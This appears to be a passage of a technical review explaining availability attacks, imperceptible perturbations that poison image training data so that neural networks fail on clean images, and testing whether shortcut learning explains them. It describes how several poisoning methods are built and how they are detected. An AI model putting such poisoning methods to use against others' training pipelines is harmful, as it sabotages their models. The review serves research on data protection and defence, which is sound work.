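# Shortcut Learning as an Explanation of Availability Attacks on Neural Networks

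## Availability attacks and the shortcut explanation

An availability attack changes training data so that models trained on it perform badly on clean data in general. In the best-studied form, the attacker adds a perturbation too faint for a person to notice to each training image and leaves every label correct. A neural network trained on these images fits them almost perfectly but fails on ordinary photographs of the same things. The leading explanation is that the perturbation is a simpler predictor of the label than the image's original content, so the network learns the perturbation instead.

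Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, list generalization attacks, delusive attacks and unlearnable examples as names for the technique, and they call the altered data an unlearnable dataset. The technique is usually meant to protect data. For example, people may want to publish photographs without a company being able to scrape them and train a model. The "attacker" is then the sympathetic party, and some papers reverse the terms. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to keep models from retaining data, call the person who perturbs the data the defender and the person who trains the model the adversary.

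### Who perturbs, who trains, and what counts as success

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) uses the older terms "poisoner" and "victim". The poisoner can perturb the training images but does not know the victim's network architecture, starting weights or training routine. The victim then trains a network from scratch on the released images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds that the poisoner cannot change the images once they are public. Most experiments let the poisoner alter the whole training set, which is the easiest case for the attack.

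Researchers measure an attack's success by clean test accuracy, the victim's accuracy on unperturbed test images. The standard test uses ResNet-18, a convolutional network of moderate size, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. ResNet-18 reaches about 94% after training on clean CIFAR-10, and a successful attack lowers this to close to 10%, the accuracy of guessing. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, random noise of the size these attacks use only lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 90.52%.

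Random noise can do damage, however, if the attacker assigns it by class. A class-wise perturbation adds the same pattern to every image of a class, so that image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ becomes $x_i + \delta_{y_i}$, and CIFAR-10 needs only ten patterns. A sample-wise perturbation differs for each image, $x_i + \delta_i$, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images need 50,000 patterns. Huang and colleagues found that random noise drawn separately for each image hardly hurt the network, while one random pattern per class ruined its clean accuracy after about fifteen passes through the data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that class-wise patterns have a practical weakness, because a leak involving one image can let the trainer remove the pattern from the rest of its class. The effect of class-wise patterns is also easier to explain, since a pattern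 that always accompanies the label "dog" predicts that label, but it is much harder to see what 50,000 different perturbations might have in common.

### The objective that the attacks approximate

Formally, the attacker faces a bilevel problem, that is, one optimization problem with a second one inside it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta(\delta)),y\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

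In the constraint on the right, the victim picks the network parameters $\theta$ that minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the training penalty for wrong predictions) on the perturbed images. In the expression on the left, the attacker picks the perturbations $\delta$ that maximize the resulting network's loss on clean images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The set $\Delta$ contains the perturbations small enough to pass unnoticed. The formula has no term for simplicity or shortcuts.

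Nobody can solve this problem directly for a neural network, because each update to $\delta$ would require training the victim model in full and then differentiating through the entire training run. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) notes that the inner problem can be replaced with an exact mathematical condition for convex models such as support vector machines, but deep networks are not convex. Every practical attack therefore replaces the problem with an easier one, and these substitutes differ widely.

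### How the optimized attacks work, and why their authors thought they did

Error-minimizing noise, the method of Huang and colleagues, turns the attacker's maximization into a second minimization:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

The attacker trains a surrogate network (a stand-in for the unknown victim) for a few steps, then shifts the pixels of each training image in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss, clips the change to the permitted size $\epsilon$, and repeats both stages until the surrogate makes almost no errors. The class-wise version accumulates these shifts in one pattern per class. ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 94.77% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and from 94.95% to 16.42% with class-wise noise. Huang and colleagues originally reasoned that training changes a network only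 in response to error, so if the noise has already removed the error, there is "nothing" left to learn from the image. For class-wise noise, they also argued that the noise correlates explicitly with the label and the network learns it in place of the real content. This is very nearly the shortcut explanation, but they did not extend it to sample-wise noise, where they saw no explicit correlation with the label.

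Adversarial poisoning instead perturbs images to raise a network's loss. Fowl and colleagues train a network on clean data, freeze it, and perturb each training image against it, as they would to make an adversarial example (an image altered to fool a finished model). In a class-targeted variant, they push every image of one class toward the same wrong class. The untargeted attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25% and the targeted attack reduced it to 7.25%, both below chance. Huang and colleagues had reported that sample-wise noise of this kind does not stop learning, but they used 20 optimization steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and simulated data augmentation. The stronger optimization may explain the disagreement.

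Fowl and colleagues explained the attack by features of the wrong class. A dog image perturbed toward "cat" carries faint cat features, the victim learns to associate these with the label "dog", and it then classifies clean images of cats as dogs. Victims did confuse the same pairs of classes that the targeted attack had paired. When the perturbed images were relabelled with the class they had moved toward, a victim trained on them reached 75.69% accuracy on clean data instead of 6.25%. As a control, they labelled photographs of house numbers with the crafting network's predictions. Training on these gave far lower accuracy, so the labels alone did not explain the result. Their victims also reached 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed training images, which counts against any explanation in which poisoned networks have nothing to learn, at least for this attack. A cat feature that predicts "dog"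 only in the training set can still be a shortcut, so this explanation and the shortcut explanation are compatible.

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) introduced DeepConfuse, which stays closer to the bilevel problem. A generator network takes an image and outputs its perturbation. In each of 500 rounds, a fresh classifier trains on perturbed images while the program records its training trajectory. The program then replays the trajectory and, at each point, adjusts the generator so that the classifier's next update would do more harm on clean data. Training on the perturbed data reduced the accuracy of their small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 77.28% to 28.77%. Feng and colleagues conjectured that the victim classifier overfits to the noise, and they tested this by giving it perturbations without the images. It correctly classified 72.98% of the perturbations generated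 from CIFAR-10 test images. They suggested that networks behave linearly enough for the noise to contribute most of the reduction in training loss. Of the original explanations for these attacks, this one is closest to the later consensus.

Yuan and Wu's attack, NTGA, avoids simulating training at all. It relies on a theoretical result about extremely wide networks: at training time $t$, the average prediction of such networks on held-out images has a closed form,

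$$\bar f(X_m) = K_{mn}K_{nn}^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\right)Y_n$$

where $Y_n$ holds the training labels, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the matrices $K$ hold similarity scores between images as this class of networks measures them (the neural tangent kernel). The attacker differentiates the held-out loss straight through the formula and adjusts the perturbations. In the experiments of Yuan and Wu, ResNet-18 fell from 91.92% to 33.29%.

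Their reasons mostly concern transfer to unknown victims. A surrogate that averages over infinitely many wide networks has a smoother loss, so the optimum it leads to should also work on other networks. The perturbations also work together across images, and the evidence for this is good. ResNet-18 kept 89.78% accuracy when each perturbation was computed on its own, but only 39.68% when they were computed jointly in blocks of 4,000 images. Yuan and Wu also noticed that a smaller $t$ gives simpler, smoother-looking noise, which they connected with earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns first. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that several newer attacks outperform NTGA.

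### Comparing attacks of different sizes

A ten-point gap between results from two papers may be weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another, because reported results for the same attack also vary widely. DeepConfuse reduces ResNet-18's accuracy to 41.10% according to Yuan and Wu, 31.10% according to Fowl and colleagues, and 28.77% according to Yu and colleagues. The last figure is identical to the one Feng and colleagues had reported for their own, much smaller network.

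The attacks also use different perturbation budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Most attacks cap the change to any single number at 8/255 (an L-infinity budget). Others, including LSP and autoregressive (AR) perturbations, cap the perturbation's total length, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes (an L2 budget). LSP perturbations are synthetic, and Yu and colleagues generated them randomly, without optimization. In AR perturbations, each pixel is a fixed linear combination of its neighbours. If all 3,072 numbers change by $\epsilon$, the length is $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4\,\epsilon$, so the two kinds of budget can be compared.

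| Attack | Budget as stated | Largest L2 length | Root-mean-square change at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise, adversarial poisoning, NTGA | 8/255 per value | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| DeepConfuse | 0.032 per value | 1.77 | 8.2/255 |
| LSP, as first published | L2 length of √3072 × 6/255 | 1.30 | 6/255 |
| AR | L2 length of 1 | 1.00 | 4.6/255 |

An AR perturbation therefore has at most 57% of the maximum L2 length allowed for an attack at 8/255, and an LSP perturbation at most 75%. The two kinds of budget are not fully equivalent, because an L2 budget does not cap each value separately. An LSP or AR perturbation may therefore exceed 8/255 in places where the other attacks cannot. Still, if AR matches an attack at 8/255, it does so with less total change.

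### Shortcuts

The term "shortcut" comes from work on naturally occurring failures. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data from a different one, where the intended rule would still succeed. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. Every training star is at the top right or bottom left and every moon is in one of the other two corners, so the network learns the corners instead of the shapes. It does well on any test with the same layout but can only guess once the shapes move. A familiar example from photographs is a network that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from learning the corner rule,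 so whether a feature can serve as a shortcut depends on the learner as well as the data.

Yu and colleagues applied the idea to availability attacks. They found that a linear classifier could sort the perturbations from several quite different attacks by label almost without error, and proposed that all of these attacks succeed by planting a shortcut. Unlike grass, a planted shortcut is nearly invisible and spread over the whole picture. Clean test images expose it, because they are the unfamiliar distribution for a model trained on poisoned images, as Yu and colleagues note in a footnote. The familiar distribution would be new images with the perturbation added.

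Zhang and colleagues use "shortcut" more narrowly in their survey, to mean a perturbation that the attacker constructs from knowledge of the data, without gradients. They count AR and LSP as shortcuts, but put error-minimizing noise, adversarial poisoning and NTGA in a separate category based on training error. This is a reasonable way to sort methods by construction, but it excludes optimized noise by definition. Yu and colleagues' explanation needs the broader sense, in which a shortcut is any feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is meant for.

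Even in the broader sense, the shortcut explanation bundles together four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

1. The perturbations are simple. This concerns the noise alone, and one can test it without training a victim, by fitting a very limited classifier to the perturbations. It needs a measure of simplicity, and linear separability (whether a linear classifier can give every perturbation its correct label) is the usual choice.

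2. Simplicity is enough for an attack. To test this, one builds perturbations to be simple, with no optimization against any network, and checks whether clean accuracy collapses. The effect of an optimized attack cannot settle the matter, since its noise may have other properties that do the work.

3. Simplicity is required. Yu and colleagues write of linear separability as necessary, but several attacks that share a property do not show that an attack lacking it would fail. One effective counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues offer AR perturbations as one. How far the refutation reaches depends on the measure, because noise that defeats a linear classifier could still be easy for a convolutional network.

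4. The network learns the perturbation in place of content. Here the subject is the trained victim, and its low clean accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. A network may have learned content features, the properties of the original image that predict its class on clean data, and simply give them too little weight in its final layer. Distinguishing that from a network with no such features means looking inside it, or retraining part of it on clean images.

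## How simple the perturbations are when measured

To test whether perturbations are simple, Yu and colleagues fitted weak classifiers to the CIFAR-10 perturbations alone, without the images, for DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisoning. They generated the perturbations with each attack's published code, gave each one its image's label, flattened it into a vector of 3,072 numbers and rescaled the vector to length 1. They fitted a linear classifier, which has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class and assigns a perturbation $\delta$ to the class with the largest score $w_k\cdot\delta$. It can add up evidence from separate pixels but cannot recognize a shape that appears in different places. They also fitted a slightly stronger model, a two-layer network with 30 hidden units.

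| Data | Training accuracy, linear (%) | Training accuracy, two-layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations from error-minimizing noise, targeted adversarial poisoning, NTGA and DeepConfuse (each) | 100 | 100 |
| Perturbations from untargeted adversarial poisoning | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| Clean images, for comparison | 49.9 | 70.1 |

The linear classifier could fit only half of the clean photographs. It fit all or nearly all of the perturbations from every attack except untargeted adversarial noise, and adding 30 hidden units almost closed that gap.

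Yu and colleagues also plotted the perturbations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Perturbations of the same class formed clusters, whereas clean images of different classes were mixed together. Such plots are weak evidence because, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, linearly separable points can look mixed in a t-SNE plot. For example, when Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) plotted error-minimizing noise in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, some points lay among those of other classes, although a linear classifier had sorted this kind of noise without a mistake.

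The surrogates behind these attacks use ReLU, an activation function that passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, which might make the noise computed with it linearly separable. To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and recomputed the error-minimizing and adversarial noise. The linear classifier again fitted 100% of the error-minimizing and targeted noise, and 92.7% of the untargeted noise. This rules out ReLU as the cause for those two attacks, but Yu and colleagues did not repeat the control for DeepConfuse or NTGA. The control also does not rule out local linearity in general, because a Tanh network is close to linear near any one image.

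Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurement on more attacks and with 500 optimization steps instead of 50. They added LSP, a "robust" version of error-minimizing noise computed against an adversarially trained surrogate, and the one-pixel shortcut, which changes the same pixel in every image of a class. Their linear classifier fitted at least 99.93% of the perturbations in every set except AR, where it fitted 39.58%, below the 53.88% it reached on clean images. The shortcut explanation's first claim, that the perturbations are simple, therefore holds on this measure for every optimized attack in the two studies.

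### What the perturbations of a class have in common

Class-wise noise is trivially linearly separable. If ten different patterns have the same length, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any of the others, so the patterns can serve as the weight vectors of a perfect linear classifier. The separability of sample-wise noise needs another explanation.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports the cosine similarity between pairs of perturbations, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For NTGA, the average was 0.776 within a class and 0.232 between classes. For error-minimizing noise, it was 0.123 within a class and 0.002 between classes, and for adversarial noise, 0.025 and 0.004. NTGA computes a perturbation for each image, but its perturbations within a class are so similar that it is nearly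 a class-wise attack.

Even a similarity of 0.123 is enough for a linear classifier to detect the class. If perturbations of length 1 have an average similarity of $s$ within a class, their mean has length $\sqrt{s}$, which is 0.35 for error-minimizing noise. About 12% of each perturbation's squared length then belongs to a pattern that the whole class shares, and the rest is particular to the image. If a linear classifier uses these class means as its weights, a perturbation scores about 0.123 on its own class and about 0.002 on another. If the rest of the perturbation pointed in a random direction, it would typically shift a score by only 0.006, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Real perturbations have more structure than that, so these figures are a rough guide, but they show how a linear classifier can easily detect the class from noise that differs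 from image to image.

Ren and colleagues turned the same idea into a quantity that an attacker can optimize. Their Classwise Separability Discriminant starts from the centroid of each class's perturbations. It compares $\sigma_i$, the average distance from the perturbations of class $i$ to their centroid, with $d_{i,j}$, the distance between the centroids of classes $i$ and $j$, and averages over all pairs of the $M$ classes:

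$$\mathcal{L}_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}$$

A low value means that the clusters are tight and far apart, so a linear classifier can separate them, but it may also be able to separate clusters with a high value. With the cosine similarities above, error-minimizing noise would score about 3.8, which suggests heavy overlap, yet a linear classifier can separate it perfectly. The discriminant is therefore better as a training objective than as a test of separability.

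Ren and colleagues added the discriminant to the objective for generating noise against contrastive learning, in which a network trains without labels by learning to match two altered copies of the same image. The original noise uses no label information, and a network trained on it with labels still reached 92.86% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, against 93.79% after clean training. Adding the discriminant reduced accuracy to 10.67%. Since this term is the main difference between the two attacks, the result is good evidence that the class signal causes the drop.

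Another of their experiments suggests that the class signal explains only part of the effect of error-minimizing noise. They moved each perturbation to a different image of the same class, which leaves the set of perturbations and their labels unchanged. The victim's clean accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74%. Their own noise, which has a stronger class signal, remained just as effective after the same swap, with clean accuracy at 10.67% before and 10.16% after. Some of the effect of error-minimizing noise must therefore depend on the fit between a perturbation and its own image, which a classifier given only the perturbations cannot detect.

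### Perturbations alone and perturbed images

A victim model trains on the sum $x+\delta$ of an image and its perturbation, never on perturbations alone. A linear score for this sum is $w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$, and the first term can be much larger than the second. A uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, whereas a perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel value has a length of at most 1.74. To separate the perturbed images, a linear classifier has to find weights that respond to the perturbations but hardly at all to the original images.

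Both Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Zhu, Yu and Gao fitted linear classifiers to perturbed CIFAR-10 images. The table gives training accuracies in percent. The first two columns of figures come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and the other two from Zhu, Yu and Gao. The two-layer network used by Zhu, Yu and Gao had 3,072 hidden units, making it much wider than that of Yu and colleagues.

| Attack | Perturbation alone, linear | Perturbed image, linear | Perturbed image, linear | Perturbed image, two-layer |
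|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 53.94 | 46.53 | 57.33 |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 100 | 100 | 99.99 | 99.77 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 100 | 77.21 | 78.49 | 99.41 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 100 | 62.40 | 82.48 | 97.52 |
| NTGA | 100 | 31.48 | 97.39 | 99.13 |

Adversarial poisoning is among the most damaging of these attacks, yet a linear classifier can hardly fit its images better than clean ones in one study and fits only about four fifths of them in the other. Robust error-minimizing noise is similar. Zhu, Yu and Gao raised its budget in steps to 8/255 and the images never became linearly separable, although ResNet-18 scored only 25.30% on clean images after training on the perturbed ones. With ordinary error-minimizing noise, a linear classifier reached 93.15% at a quarter of that budget. Linear separability of the training images therefore doesn't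 explain why attacks work, even among the optimized ones. The signal is still simple, since a two-layer network fits all four kinds of image almost perfectly.

The two NTGA figures, 31.48% and 97.39%, contradict each other. The groups may have used different perturbations, since ResNet-18 had 40.78% clean accuracy after training on the NTGA data of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, but 11.23% after training on that of Zhu, Yu and Gao. NTGA noise is highly similar within each class, which makes the 97.39% figure easier to believe, at least for the data Zhu, Yu and Gao used.

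Zhu, Yu and Gao define the linear separability rate of a dataset as the highest accuracy that any linear classifier can reach on it:

$$\beta_S=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{linear}}}\mathrm{Acc}(f,S)$$

In practice, researchers train one classifier and report its accuracy, which is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. The three studies obtained 46.53%, 49.9% and about 53.9% for the same clean images, so the first two figures must be too low. An accuracy of 100% cannot be an underestimate, but differences of a few points between lower figures mean little.

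For random class-wise noise, Zhu, Yu and Gao also prove that the perturbed images themselves become separable. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes $N$ images, each with $d$ values between 0 and 1, and $C$ classes. Each class receives one pattern $v_k$ whose entries are $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, independently and with equal probability. A linear classifier can then separate the perturbed images with a probability of at least

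$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The proof uses the patterns as weight vectors. An image $x$ of class $y$ scores $v_y\cdot(x+v_y)=d\epsilon^2+v_y\cdot x$ for its own class, because each of the $d$ entries of the pattern contributes $\epsilon^2$. For a wrong class $k$ it scores $v_k\cdot v_y+v_k\cdot x$. Random patterns are nearly perpendicular to one another and to any fixed image, so with high probability every dot product of a pattern with the image is smaller than $d\epsilon^2/3$ in absolute value, and every dot product of two different patterns is below $d\epsilon^2/4$. The right class then scores more than $\tfrac{2}{3}d\epsilon^2$ and a wrong class less than $\tfrac{7}{12}d\epsilon^2$. Theorem 4.2 extends this to patterns made of uniform regions, with the number of regions replacing $d$ in the bound.

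These guarantees are vacuous for CIFAR-10. At $\epsilon=8/255$, with 50,000 images and ten classes, the bound is far below zero. It becomes positive only when images have about 253,000 values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. For region patterns, a positive bound requires at least 420 regions at any budget, but the patterns in the experiments have between 4 and 64. The conclusion still nearly holds in practice. When Zhu, Yu and Gao added random patterns at 8/255 to CIFAR-10 and used those same patterns as weights, without training, the classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 images right. The theorems cover only random class-wise noise, so the evidence for optimized sample-wise noise is experimental.

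Zhu, Yu and Gao use this measurement to detect poisoned data. They train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on a suspect dataset and flag the data if training accuracy exceeds 70%. This needs no clean copies, because such models are too simple to reach that accuracy on clean images. Neither model flagged any of three clean datasets. The linear classifier missed six of the poisoned datasets and the two-layer network missed one, which contained the contrastive noise that Ren and colleagues had started from. That noise also does little harm to training with labels, so the miss supports the link between a simple class signal and damage.

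Zhu, Yu and Gao observed that random crops and flips easily destroy the linear separability their detector relies on. Under stronger augmentation, their two-layer network fitted 27.28% of error-minimizing images and 27.41% of clean ones. Yet most victims train with random crops and flips and still fail on clean images. A convolutional victim must therefore be able to use the signal after it has moved by a few pixels, and fitting a linear classifier to fixed pixel positions does not test for that.

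### How much a perfect score proves

A linear classifier can also reach 100% for reasons that have nothing to do with the perturbations. Stack $n$ perturbations as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires $n\le d$, then the equation $XW=Y$ has a solution for every possible table of labels $Y$, for example

$$W=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}Y$$

If each image has more values than there are training images, a linear classifier could fit the true labels, shuffled labels or random labels equally well. This is a concern for large images. The 100-class ImageNet subset common in this literature has 129,395 training images, and each has 150,528 values at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. Perfect training accuracy on sample-wise perturbations of that subset would therefore be almost no evidence that they share a class signal.

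CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, or about sixteen images per dimension. A standard counting result shows that a linear classifier has an even chance of perfectly fitting two classes with random labels when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and almost no chance when there are far more. Yu and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues both measured CIFAR-10 perturbations, so their scores of 100% point to real structure. The accuracy of about 50% on clean images confirms that the classifier cannot fit arbitrary data. A better baseline would be random noise drawn separately for each image, or the real perturbations with shuffled labels, but neither group reports one.

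A classifier fitted to some of the perturbations could label the rest correctly only if the signal were common to the class, so held-out accuracy would settle the matter at any image size. Yu et al. and Sandoval-Segura et al. report only training accuracy. The nearest substitute is to test networks trained on perturbed images. Feng et al.'s classifier recognized 73% of the perturbations made for test images, and Zhu, Yu and Gao found higher rates with ResNet-18. After training on error-minimizing images, it correctly labelled 99.99% of held-out perturbed images and 99.98% of the perturbations alone, but only 10.00% of clean images. After training on NTGA images, it correctly labelled 99.98% of both the perturbed images and the perturbations alone, and 10.10% of clean images.

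These victim models had not memorized the noise of individual images, so the perturbations within each class must share a signal. ResNet-18's success doesn't show that this signal is linear, because ResNet-18 can also learn nonlinear patterns. Zhu, Yu and Gao did not run this test on adversarial poisoning, where held-out accuracy would be most useful because the noise has the lowest within-class similarity of the optimized attacks they compared.

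### Why optimization might lead to linear perturbations

None of the optimized attacks asks for linear separability in its objective. If the surrogate is itself linear, however, separability follows directly. Take two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ and a surrogate that scores images by $w\cdot x$. Its loss falls as $y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)$ rises. An attacker who wants to minimize the loss within an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ therefore solves

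$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,w\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|,\qquad \delta^*=\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Each pixel value contributes to the product separately, so the best choice moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. (This ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.) The image $x$ does not appear in the solution, so an attacker who could choose 50,000 different perturbations ends up with only two, and $w$ separates them perfectly. If the attacker wants to maximize the loss instead, as in adversarial poisoning, the two patterns swap and $-w$ separates them, also perfectly.

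A targeted attack that pushes class $y$ toward a fixed class $t$ has the solution $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_t-w_y)$, which is again one pattern per class. An untargeted attack that works against one rival class at a time may push different images of class $y$ toward different wrong classes, so with ten classes it may produce up to nine patterns for class $y$. This may be why untargeted noise was the hardest for the linear classifier of Yu and colleagues, but nobody has tested this explanation.

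Deep surrogates are only approximately linear, and only near a given image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\cdot\delta$, so the best small step is again $\epsilon$ times a sign pattern, but the gradient now differs from image to image. Local linearity therefore cannot make the perturbations of a class alike unless the gradients within that class also agree to some extent.

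Error-minimizing noise has a feedback loop that could make perturbations within a class similar. Once the surrogate starts to rely on a direction that several of these perturbations share, the gradient for every image of that class contains the same direction, and the next round of perturbations strengthens it. Adversarial poisoning uses a frozen surrogate and has no such loop, which would fit its much lower within-class similarity. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from how the attacks work, and no experiment has isolated the loop.

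In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggested that linear separability is "an easy solution" for the optimization to find, and left the reason to future work. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) partly explain why in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. Their attack, PIL, uses a linear surrogate and signed gradient steps, much as in the derivation above. They also report that existing attacks make deep victims behave more like linear models, even though the attacks were not designed to do so. If a surrogate that trains on its own perturbed images, as in error-minimizing noise, also becomes more linear, the linear case becomes a better approximation with every round. However, their finding concerns trained victims, and it does not explain separable noise from a surrogate trained only on clean data.

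In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) doubt that linear separability is the right explanation for these attacks. They found that linear classifiers trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images still reach more than 30% accuracy on clean test images, while deep networks fall to about 10%. If a linear shortcut were the whole explanation, it should harm a linear model at least as much as a deep one. They instead propose an explanation based on mutual information, which measures how much the network's features for perturbed images reveal about its features for the clean versions. They prove an upper bound on this quantity that contains the term $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\log\det\Sigma_Y$, where $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance of the perturbed features within class $Y$. If the other terms stay fixed, the bound falls as the features within a class become more tightly clustered.

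Across the attacks compared, larger drops in mutual information went with larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). This does not show that the loss of information causes the loss of accuracy. A network that relies on a class signal in the noise would map all images of a class to similar features, so low mutual information could just as well be a result of shortcut learning. The linear-model result is harder to reconcile with the shortcut explanation, because it means that pixel-level separability cannot by itself account for how badly deep networks do. But mutual information, as a measure of the network's features, does not explain why separate optimizations with different objectives and surrogates produce noise that is linearly separable in the pixels, which is still an open question for deep surrogates.

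## Perturbations built to be simple

Experiments with optimized noise can't show whether simplicity is enough for an attack to work, so several groups built simple perturbations directly. Random noise is the easiest case. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise still reaches about 90% accuracy on clean images when each training image gets its own pattern, but its accuracy can fall to about chance when all the images in a class share one. Neither kind of noise contains object features, so the difference must come from the link between pattern and label.

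### Random noise and region patterns

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, tested class-wise noise with different spatial arrangements. They compared Gaussian noise, which has an independent random value for every pixel, with "Regions" patterns. A Regions-$p$ pattern is a grid of $p$ equal square cells, each filled with its own random colour. On a 32 × 32 image, Regions-4 has four cells of 16 × 16 pixels and Regions-16 has sixteen cells of 8 × 8. They scaled every pattern to an L2 norm of 1, or 3 on the larger STL-10 images, so that the root-mean-square change was the same for both image sizes. They then trained a ResNet-18 with the usual random crops and flips. The table gives its clean test accuracy in percent.

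| Class-wise pattern | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.62 | 75.30 | 96.40 | 83.65 |
| Gaussian noise | 18.45 | 73.90 | 9.68 | 72.07 |
| Regions-4 | 20.75 | 9.14 | 9.80 | 41.36 |
| Regions-16 | 15.75 | 2.99 | 6.39 | 31.21 |

On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise lowers the network's accuracy by 1.4 points, while Regions-16 removes nearly all of it. Yet both attacks consist of 100 fixed patterns of the same length, and a linear classifier given only the patterns can classify either set without error, so the arrangement of the pixels must matter as well.

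One likely reason is that convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels. If a network averages the image over an 8 × 8 area, a uniform cell keeps its full strength, whereas independent noise shrinks to about an eighth. The amount of training data may also matter. Gaussian noise fails on the two datasets with only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the network may need many examples to pick out a pattern of independent pixels.

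The damage also depends on the size of the perturbations. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the L2 length to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 47.35% with Regions-16, 57.48% with Regions-4 and 93.76% with Gaussian noise, which no longer did any harm. Shrinking all the patterns equally doesn't make them less separable, because the same pattern still gives the largest dot product. Even at the full length, class-wise Gaussian noise does little damage to some networks other than ResNet-18.

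### Patterns that people can see

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, had already tried three simple patterns at larger sizes. For the first, they chose a random set of pixel values for each class and set those values to maximum brightness in every image of the class. They drew a number for each of the 3,072 values from a normal distribution with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.2, and selected the values whose number exceeded 0.5, only 22 on average.

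The second pattern is a watermark of the class number in handwritten digits. Airplanes are class 0 in CIFAR-10, so every airplane gets a half-transparent zero, but the handwriting differs from image to image. The third pattern uses 32 squares for each class, which may overlap, and brightens or darkens each square by 10%.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached at most 40% accuracy with any of the three patterns, compared with just over 70% on unmodified data. That baseline is far below the usual 94% because Evtimov and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs (passes through the data) with little tuning, so the size of the drop isn't comparable with those in other papers. However, they report the best accuracy over several learning rates and random seeds, which is a demanding standard for an attack. They also tested an earlier optimized attack by Fowl and others, under which accuracy reached up to 60%.

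They repeated the pixel and watermark experiments on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. ResNet-18 reached up to 90% accuracy on the modified training images but less than 30% on clean ones, compared with more than 50% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, strong augmentation with rotations and brightness changes removed the effect of the brightness pattern, but not that of the bright pixels. These results are early evidence that a simple class signal can stop a network from learning useful content. They don't show whether a faint signal can, because the watermarks are visible and the selected pixels change by far more than 8/255.

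### How Yu and colleagues made synthetic perturbations

Yu and colleagues wanted noise that was simple, hard to see and different for every image. Their linearly separable synthetic perturbations (LSP) start from a method Isabelle Guyon devised in 2003 to generate artificial classification problems. The published algorithm works as follows for CIFAR-10.

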